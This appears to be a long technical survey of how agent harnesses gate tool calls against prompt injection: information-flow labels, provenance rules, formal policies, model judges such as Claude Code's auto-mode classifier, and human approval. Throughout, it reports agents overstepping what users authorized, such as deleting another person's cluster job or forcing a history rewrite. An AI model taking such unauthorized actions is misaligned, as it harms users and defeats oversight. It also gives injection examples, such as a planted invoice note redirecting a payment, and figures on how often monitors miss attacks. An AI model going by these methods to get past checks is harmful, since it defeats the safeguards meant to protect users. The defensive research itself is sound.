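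In SPA, a planner model writes the complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step: loading a stored result, calling a tool, asking a quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching, and looping. An argument can be a fixed value or refer to an earlier result, but it can't contain a calculation. Software can therefore list everything each argument depends on.

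A checker then goes through the plan and labels each future value. If a tool call breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan. Unlike Soteria, SPA doesn't let the model repair a rejected plan, so that the planner can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. If the plan passes, a deterministic interpreter runs exactly those steps in the same order.

SPA's quarantined model receives only the inputs of its current step and must return data in a declared format. Its output inherits the labels of its inputs, so a summary of an untrusted email is also labeled untrusted. SPA saves each result with its label. On later requests, the planner receives a description of the stored result but not its contents. On Tuesday, it can plan to load the invoice without reading it, and the account number is still marked as untrusted.

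### The label of a payment

Each SPA label has two parts. Confidentiality *c* measures how sensitive a value is, and integrity *i* measures how far its source can be trusted. When a value depends on two others, it takes the higher confidentiality and the lower integrity. If the levels form a simple scale, the rule is

$$(c_1, i_1) \sqcup (c_2, i_2) = (\max(c_1, c_2),\ \min(i_1, i_2))$$

Suppose a company uses two levels for each part, with public below private and untrusted below trusted. It labels the employee's request (public, trusted) and incoming mail (private, untrusted). The payment combines the supplier's name from the request with the account number from the mail:

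$$(\text{public}, \text{trusted}) \sqcup (\text{private}, \text{untrusted}) = (\text{private}, \text{untrusted})$$

The company allows `pay` to receive private data but requires trusted input. The payment meets the confidentiality condition but fails the integrity condition, so SPA rejects the plan before the agent opens the mailbox. The verdict is therefore the same whether the invoice is genuine or forged.

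The safer program from earlier, which pays the account in the company's supplier record, would also fail, partly because the amount comes from the invoice. Even if the employee stated the amount in her request, the program would fail because it pays only if the account on the invoice matches the record. Whoever wrote the invoice can therefore influence whether the payment happens, so SPA adds the condition's label to every step that depends on the condition. If she did state the amount, the program would pass if it skipped the comparison and paid the account on file. The money would go to the right account, but nobody would find out that the invoice listed a different one.

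Girrens and Wang tested how these rules affect performance and security on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, using GPT-5.4-nano. Without labels, SPA completed 53% of the tasks and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. With labels, it completed 29% and none of the 949 attacks succeeded. The check stopped about 53% of runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to an action that required trusted input. When they split the tasks over several requests, labels reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.2%.

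On these figures, the labels had a large downside and prevented very few attacks. But a plan fixed in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, leaving only four for the labels to prevent on the single-request tasks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark barely tests attacks stored in memory until a later request, the case SPA was designed for.

### A source rule for each parameter

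SPA sets one required level of trust for all the inputs to a tool. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) proposes AuthGraph, which has a separate rule for each important parameter. A planner model that sees only the user's request and the list of tools writes the expected calls. For each parameter, it specifies whether the value may come from the user's text, from the output of particular tools, from reasoning about that output, or from anywhere.

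In their example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. An attacker has added an instruction to a hotel listing telling agents to use the flight code EVIL-123. The rule for `book_flight` allows only codes from `search_flights`, which returned FL-456 and FL-789. The checker searches those results for EVIL-123, doesn't find it, and flags the booking. If the company treated all travel sites as untrusted, a single trust level couldn't distinguish EVIL-123 from the codes that `search_flights` returned.

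If the checker can't find the value in the allowed output, a language model decides. Under the published instructions, this model should object only if it can quote an injected sentence from the allowed source. Taken literally, that means it would accept EVIL-123, because the injected sentence is in the hotel listing, not the flight results. Even so, when Wang and colleagues removed the parameter check, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 18%.

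They also ran CaMeL on the same tasks, and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | Tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

The task-completion figures exclude attacks. The number of tasks CaMeL completes depends on how researchers set it up. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another adapted run on AgentDojo in which, again, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

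AuthGraph's result on AgentDyn leaves out two successful attacks, from a sample of 60. In both, the user had told the agent to act on the contents of a source, and the attacker had changed that source. For example, a user might ask an agent to invite Alice to a project, using the address in a file. If an attacker replaces the address, the agent calls the same tools with values from the same sources as in a legitimate run, so AuthGraph can't tell the runs apart. Wang and colleagues argue that the user chose to trust the file. They estimate that about 40% of AgentDyn tasks involve this kind of trust.

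"Pay the March invoice" could be such a task. If the planner writes a rule that the account number must come from `get_supplier`, the checker should flag account 9026. If the planner instead treats the request as permission to use whatever the invoice contains, both account numbers pass.

### When labels only get stricter

CaMeL and SPA label each value separately. APPA keeps one label for everything the agent has read, because a model could use any of it in its next call. The label is a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may see the data and *t* is the level of trust. After each new read, the agent keeps only the readers allowed by both labels and the lower level of trust:

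$$(R, t) \wedge (R', t') = (R \cap R',\ \min(t, t'))$$

Suppose the assistant reads an order that both the employee and the supplier, Alder Paper, may see, then checks the company's bank balance, which only the employee may see. The combined set of permitted readers now contains only the employee, so the assistant can no longer email Alder Paper, even to confirm the payment.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data cannot lift such a restriction. The agent needs permission for that one call, or an approved function that removes the sensitive part. It can also avoid the restriction by reading the data in a separate branch, which can return only a value from a fixed list and which the harness then discards. For the errand, the branch could open the PDF and report either "matches the supplier record" or "does not match", so the main agent would never read the grey note. An injection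 could still make the branch report the wrong result.

In tests on two sets of simulated workflows, APPA completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs.

### A trusted source with the wrong value

A value can be wrong even when its source is trustworthy. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to her manager, but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, so a check based only on provenance allows the email.

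The IntentFlow system also compares each important argument with a record of what the user authorized, using a directory written by hand to translate phrases such as "my manager" into an address. On 50 cases like this one, a provenance check allowed all 50 wrong calls, while IntentFlow blocked them all and completed 50 matching legitimate tasks. On a broader set of 200 attacks, 50.5% succeeded against provenance alone and 12% against IntentFlow. The attacks that still succeeded all changed text such as an email's subject or a file's contents, which IntentFlow doesn't try to protect.

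These results come from favourable conditions. The benchmark's input to IntentFlow specified what the user had authorized and which documents contained injections. In practice, a system would have to determine both.

In the errand, the account number in the supplier record would count as trusted even if a colleague had mistyped it. The label shows where the number came from, but someone has to ask the bank or the supplier to find out whose account it is.

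### Tools the agent finds during the run

Agents can also retrieve new tools. A tool's name, description and schema take up space in the model's context, so some harnesses load them only when the model searches for them. With Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a developer marks a tool with `defer_loading`, and its definition stays out of the context until Claude finds it. Anthropic reports that this cut token use by 85% and raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 79.5% to 88.1% on tests with large sets of tools. OpenAI's *Tool search* adds the tools it finds to the end of the context.

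The model's context at the start of a run is therefore a poor guide to what the agent can do. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) describes a session in which a coding agent listed its tools, only 30% of which had been visible at the start. The tools that became visible later didn't add any new kind of effect, but this is only one session, and the agent classified the tools itself. With Anthropic's system, the developer's program still sends every tool definition with each request, so the harness can inspect the full list in advance.

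This is harder when the list of tools changes. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an MCP server can add, remove or change tools during a session and then notify the agent's software. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined 13 coding agents and found that six fix their tools at the start, while OpenAI's Codex CLI rebuilds its set for every request to the model. If a mail server added a tool for forwarding the whole mailbox after the employee had approved the plan, her approval wouldn't cover it. The harness can catch such changes by comparing a hash of each tool's definition with the hash of the approved version. It can then hold calls to any tool that is new or different.

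A gate also has to identify the tool the agent is calling. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent, Hermes, that replaces a long list of outside tools with three general ones, for searching, describing and calling. A gate that checked only the outer name would receive `tool_call` every time, whether the agent was reading a file or making a payment.

An outsider may have written the tool definitions, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. SPA has a mode that hides them from the planner. The planner uses imaginary tools that it derives from the request, and the system then matches these to real ones. In this mode, about 75% of runs failed at the matching stage, and SPA completed only 14% of tasks, even without labels.

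A new tool also comes without source rules. Ameur and colleagues tried to infer which of 150 arguments in six outside connectors determine whom or what a call reaches, and missed 26% of them. Any missed argument skips the strict check. Reading the tool's source code only partly helps. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) analysed 67 agent projects and found 23,866 places where the code might do something sensitive, such as run a command or write a file. Cui could trace an input to 41% of them and found a possible safeguard at 13%.

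IntentFlow's stricter settings block unknown tools. APPA lets the agent use unlabelled data until a later check requires the missing label, and blocks the call if no approved function can supply that label.

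## Checking pending calls with rules and with models

Suppose the payment to Alder Paper reaches the gate with every argument filled in and a record of where each value came from. The harness still has to decide whether to run the call. It can apply rules that people wrote in advance, apply rules that a model wrote for this request, or have a model read the call and decide. Many systems combine these methods.

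A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but it can test only structured data, such as an account number or a date. A model can also read the conversation and judge whether the employee's "yes, go ahead" referred to the pending payment, but its judgement may be wrong and may vary between runs.

Any gate can make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless calls that it blocks. The false-negative rate (FNR), or miss rate, is the share of dangerous calls that it lets through:

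$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless calls blocked}}{\text{all harmless calls}} \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{\text{dangerous calls allowed}}{\text{all dangerous calls}}$$

Neither rate means much alone, because a gate that blocks everything never misses a dangerous call.

### Fixed rules with a proof

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses rules written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. When an agent proposes a call, the system takes the facts it needs from the company's database and a log of earlier events. It never treats text in tool outputs as evidence, so a note in a PDF claiming that the customer has already approved a change has no effect on the decision.

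A policy contains three kinds of rules. A permit places an action in a class that the agent may perform. A requirement adds a condition, such as that the customer confirmed this exact exchange, and a forbid blocks the action outright. Given a context *c*, which consists of the call, the facts and the log, LeanGuard allows the call only if

$$\bigvee_{p} p(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r} r(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c) \;\wedge\; \text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

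A pending call is allowed only if at least one permit rule holds, every requirement that applies is met, no forbid rule applies, and every rule ran without an error. Without the last condition, a rule like "the account is not on the fraud list" could pass because the list failed to load.

Rules can also refer to the past. A rule can require that the agent looked up a supplier's record before paying that supplier, or that a condition has held ever since a certain event. LeanGuard logs an allowed call before the tool runs, so if an action is allowed only once, a second attempt is blocked even if the reply to the first was lost.

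Sankar and colleagues proved that whenever the program returns "allow", the call satisfies the policy's logical meaning. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so the gate doesn't have to prove anything while the agent waits. The theorem assumes that the facts are correct and that every important call goes through the gate. As with Soteria's formulas, a model drafted the rules and people corrected them, so the rules may still differ from the written policy.

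Tests of LeanGuard used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents ran on five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Without the gate, they made at least 33 calls that broke the Lean policy and changed a record, compared with none when the gate was on. However, the gate enforces the same rules that define a violation, as in Soteria's tests.

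LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in these tests, far more than 33 because the total covers two versions of the gate and counts every blocked attempt, including retries. Of these, 551 didn't fit the agent's tools, usually because a telecom agent tried to operate the customer's phone. Another 338 were changes the customer hadn't confirmed. But LeanGuard stopped 164 calls only because of two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 72 because of faults in the software that supplies the facts.

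Refusing calls without explanation lowered the share of completed tasks from 72.7% to 68.9%. When LeanGuard also identified the broken rule for the agent, completion was 70.9%, and the remaining drop could be due to chance. In 88 of 252 replayed denials caused by a wrong argument value, Lean found a similar call that the policy allows, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs directed a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues haven't yet given such repairs to a running agent.

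On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, the agent had read-only permission, so its success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom tasks rarely require changes, and on these the agent's ordinary success stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it can't stop harm in the agent's written reply.

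### A policy for one request

An airline can use the same rules for every customer. A general office assistant is harder to govern with fixed rules, because it should make a payment when an employee asks it to pay an invoice but not when she asks for a summary of her inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model write a new policy for each request. The model writes the policy from the request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads any outside data. Software then checks every call against the policy.

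A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of calls. In its notation, a full stop means "then", a star means "any number of times", and `@` stores a call and its result under a name. For the errand, the policy could be:

```python
search_mail* . read_attachment@inv
  . get_supplier(payee="Alder Paper")@rec
  . pay(payee="Alder Paper",
        account=PREDICATE(on_file),
        amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))
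  . send_mail(to="Alder Paper accounts")

def on_file(v):    return v == rec.result.account
def on_invoice(v): return v == inv.result.amount
```

The agent can search the mailbox freely, but it can pay only once, and only to the account in the supplier record. Account 9026 would fail the `on_file` condition. However, the model writes the policy, and nobody reviews it before it takes effect. If the model had written a condition that compares the account with the invoice instead, account 9026 would pass.

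Sapien can also handle some requests that don't contain enough information for a complete plan. If the user asks for "the tasks on my to-do list", the first policy allows the agent only to fetch the list and leaves the rest blank. A model then fills in the rest of the policy based on the list's contents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the request to the list, so its text deserves the same trust as the user's own. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore add tasks for the agent.

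Ordinary code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. In that case, the policy can send a yes-or-no question to a model that is given only the email and the document. If malicious text causes the model to answer yes wrongly, the other conditions still limit the recipient and the number of emails.

To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controls the agent, and asked whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. This is a harsher test than counting successful injections, because the agent's own resistance doesn't help. The table shows the share of attacks that the policy would have allowed, compared with a simple list of permitted tools for each task:

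| Benchmark | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (949 attacks, four models) | 13–17% | 5–7% |
| Toolathlon (212 attacks, one model) | 68% | 35% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and the attackers' goals there require the same tools as the user's task, so a list of tools can do little to stop these attacks.

On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without it. The model that writes the policy has to guess what the data will look like. In one case, its policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". A vague request also leads to a broad policy. If the user names the wrong file to delete, Sapien allows the deletion.

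### Code for facts and a model for the conversation

JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), divides the check between code and a model. Before deployment, a language model turns a company's policy into Python functions and yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a call, the functions check facts that tool records can establish, such as dates, amounts and counts. A second model, Kev, reads the policy, the conversation, the tool results and the proposed call, then answers these questions, such as whether the user confirmed the cancellation. A logical rule combines the answers.

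Kev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. This keeps its estimated cost to $0.0017 or less per airline task, compared with $0.013 to $0.023 for commercial language models in the same role. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so when "no" would mean a violation, an uncertain answer does not count against the call.

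When JevAct flags a call, the agent receives an explanation and tries again. After two flags, the feedback includes an instruction to answer the user instead of calling the tool, but JevAct lets the agent's next proposal through without checking it. JevAct can therefore make an agent more reliable, but it can't guarantee that a forbidden call won't run.

With JevAct, the share of τ²-bench telecom tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. Agents fail these tasks mainly by giving up too early, and JevAct has a separate check for that, so the gain is little evidence of how well it blocks bad calls. The gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer. On the airline tasks, four agents improved on the same measure and two got worse.

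A small test on the airline tasks measured the parts of the gate separately, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one attempt per task. The agent solved 50% of the tasks without the gate, 57% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Flagging every change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it, left the figure at 50%. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, asking for a second look at every change helped as much as the full gate, so Kev's verdicts may have added nothing in that case.

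The questions also don't cover every error. In a sample of 260 labelled calls, 101 were incorrect, and 42 of those violated none of the questions, so even perfect answers would have missed 42% of the incorrect calls. The questions encode the policy, and a call can comply with the policy but still differ from what the customer asked for.

### A model that reads the whole conversation

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, leave the whole decision to a language model. The model reads the company's policy, a checklist for the tool, the pending call and the conversation so far. It marks each requirement "met" or "not met", then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it returns a next step for the agent, such as offering travel insurance and asking for confirmation before booking. PolicyGuard checks only calls that change something.

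Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, which tests a call's arguments with fixed Python rules and can't read the conversation. These are the shares of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four attempts:

| Agent | No gate | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

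In 24 of these tasks, the agent should have refused the customer's request, and all three agents did so every time with PolicyGuard. ToolGuard reduced success for two agents because it also blocked legitimate changes. It stopped 71% to 79% of all attempted changes, while PolicyGuard stopped 37% to 58%. PolicyGuard's gains on the retail and telecom tasks were only about one percentage point.

Having a separate model review the calls seems to help. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it completed 50% of the tasks, compared with 58% under PolicyGuard. Three adversarial tests on the 24 refusal tasks counted a task as missed if any of its four attempts failed. The miss rate was 4% to 13% with PolicyGuard and 25% to 33% without it. PolicyGuard gives no guarantee about any single call, and it can't stop an agent from promising a refund in words.

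Google sells a gate of this kind to companies. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes how administrators write rules in plain English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. A language model reads these rules together with the user's prompt, the chat history, the list of tools and the proposed call. It checks that the call matches the user's request and breaks no rule. If the call fails either check, the gateway sends the agent a denial message in place of the call.

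Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* reported on the preview version of these policies in November 2026. In Google's example, a finance agent may send unreleased results only to company addresses. The policy check allows an email to the controller but blocks one to an outside investor. It also blocks the agent from deleting drafts because the user didn't ask it to. Google warns that verdicts may vary and advises customers to watch them in a dry run before enforcing them. The check doesn't cover streamed model replies. Google Cloud's overview gives no error rates, so a customer would have to measure them during the dry run.

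In the errand, paying account 9026 matches the request to pay Alder Paper. A rule that allows payments only to accounts on file would help only if the text that the judge reads includes the supplier record. Help Net Security quotes similar advice from Google, which tells customers to put any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, into the agent's instructions.

### Claude Code's auto mode

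Anthropic has published error rates for a gate in daily use. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before it ran commands or changed files, and users who saw too many of these prompts stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement that sorts calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. So do calls that the user's settings always allow, but auto mode suspends very broad settings, such as permission to run any Python command.
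2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to other files.

A call to `pay` would fall into the third tier. The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic first described) that works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, it receives the same input again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

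The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what a command would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider what is in the script. The instructions also contain more than twenty blocking rules, a few exceptions, and a description of which services the user trusts, which by default covers only the current code repository.

A request authorizes only what it states, so any choice the agent makes on its own counts as unauthorized. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else.

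If the classifier denies a call, the agent receives the denial as the tool's result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user interface.

Agents that delegate work need an additional check. When one agent assigns a task to another, the second agent receives the assignment as if a user had written it, so everything in it appears authorized. Auto mode checks the assignment when the first agent delegates it. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back, and adds a warning if it finds a problem.

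### What the error rates mean in use

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of calls. One set contained "overeager" actions from real sessions in which Claude tried to help but went further than the user had authorized.

| Test set | Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
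| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more of the dangerous calls through. The 17% miss rate comes from 9 missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, and 10 of them are overeager in this sense. The full classifier would block about 8 of the 10 overeager calls and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocks would be false alarms. The first stage alone would probably miss no more than one overeager call, but it would raise about 850 false alarms. The proportion of false alarms would change if more or fewer calls were overeager.

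A false alarm usually means only one retry, since the agent can look for another way. But an agent that keeps pursuing a harmful goal can also retry. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts at the same action are probably too similar to be independent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a forced update that overwrites the code's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It considers auto mode an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all approvals, but perhaps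 worse for people who read every request carefully.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should now never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

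Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested prompt injections for Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, so the test is weak evidence of how much the gate helps. The effect of checking calls is clearer in the results for OpenAI's Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access, and 5.8% when its automatic review was on. OpenAI has since updated that review.

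### How much the judge should see

PolicyGuard's judge reads the whole conversation, while auto mode's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's other text so that the agent can't argue for its own call, for instance by claiming that the user approved it earlier. It removes tool outputs so that injected text in a file never reaches the classifier.

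Kang and colleagues argue that a judge needs the history, because the same call can be right after one conversation and wrong after another. They put this as a theorem. Let *A* be the pending call, *H* the history, and *Y* equal 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that *Y* = 1 given both *H* and *A*. If a judge sees only *A* and gives a score *g(A)*, its smallest possible average squared error is

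$$\inf_g \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(A))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(p \mid A)\big]$$

The first term is the error that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by leaving the history out. Suppose the gate receives identical booking calls, and the customer agreed to only half of them. Without the history, even the most capable judge can do no better than give each call a score of 0.5.

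Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the dialogue or on earlier tool results. When they removed the dialogue from one version of PolicyGuard, it blocked every change in all 104 runs where the task required one. With the dialogue, the agent completed 26% of the runs of those tasks.

These results don't refute Anthropic's design, which keeps the user's messages, because Kang and colleagues removed those messages too and kept the tool results. Their theorem also concerns an ideal judge, for whom extra information can't hurt. Such information can confuse or persuade a real model. When Anthropic also gave its classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked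 for.

Anthropic's choice also has drawbacks. The classifier receives the user's "yes" but not the question she was answering, and it can't trace where a value came from. In the errand, it would receive a request to pay Alder Paper and a call with an account number that the employee never mentioned. The grey note in the PDF couldn't influence the classifier, but the classifier couldn't check whether 4471 or 9026 is the supplier's real account. Since the agent chose the number without the employee's instruction, a strict reading of the rules would block payment to either account.

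A judge that reads everything could compare the invoice with the supplier record, if the agent had opened both, but its input would then include the attacker's text. One of PolicyGuard's published templates has the judge trust values from tool results over the user's claims. This suits an airline, where a customer might lie about a booking and the database is reliable, but in the errand the employee is honest and the false account number is in a tool result.

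The harness can avoid part of this dilemma by looking up facts itself. Auto mode now does this in a few cases. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness gives the classifier the current state of the repository, and before code leaves the machine, the harness tells it whether the destination is public or private. For the payment, the harness could give the judge the employee's request, the call and the account number on file, and leave out the PDF. The judge would then detect that 9026 doesn't match the number on file, whatever the note contains.

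Someone has to decide in advance which facts the harness should look up, and consent is harder to look up than an account number. LeanGuard, for example, requires a record that the customer confirmed a change. In tests on τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues used a model to produce these records from the conversation, and found in an audit that some were wrong.

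## Asking a person to approve

A gate can also send the Alder Paper payment to an employee and wait for an answer. She may know something no rule or model can look up, such as that the supplier phoned last week about a new bank account. But she can use that knowledge only if she reads the request, and people who receive many requests tend to stop reading them.

### The tester study

Anthropic published an experiment on this in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscriptions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed,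 so nothing dangerous could run.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to work out the overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

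Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers for every command would have stopped 943 commands, raising detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to recognize too, so the testers would have been a poor backup.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is known as approval fatigue. Fatigue may not explain all of it, because testers who got through that many prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

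Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. Its staff had already switched. Willison, whose 2023 proposal CaMeL builds on, reports that they told him almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. The testers also had no stake in the code, and developers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people are reliably good at catching them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers or the classifier blocked. Still, even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

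Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode. For example, if a blocked command was enough to flag a session, the auto mode group would include more sessions in which nothing harmful happened.

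### Why people reject plans more often than calls

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous.

People may read plans more carefully, since plans come up less often and explain what the agent intends to do. But they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design. A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) makes this second explanation plausible. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky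 or destructive command.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by planting the same dangerous step in a single prompt for some users and in a plan for others. If more of the users with the plan caught it, that would show that they read more carefully. Asking users why they rejected each plan would show how many rejections concerned safety. Anthropic reports neither such an experiment nor users' reasons. If most of the 39% concerns design, a team that moved approval from calls to plans would get better work from its agents but might miss just as many dangerous steps.

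### Other studies of approval in 2026

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four screens:

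| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| User's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance.

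Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these seven. In a second group, a model screened the actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven, and participants approved 46% of them. Detecting such an action therefore offers limited protection if the only response is to refer it to a person.

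A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. This group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, and participants had approved most of those that ran. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, but it suggests that letting users write their own rules won't remove many decisions from the approval screen.

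People in these two studies stopped far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that bad requests were more common, at 6 in 12 for Hossain and colleagues and 7 in 18 for Yan, compared with one in a whole session for Anthropic. Someone who finds a problem in every second or third request has a reason to keep looking. An employee whose assistant almost always gets payments right is more like Anthropic's testers. The actions also differed, and some of Yan's were a matter of taste, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88% allowed that call.

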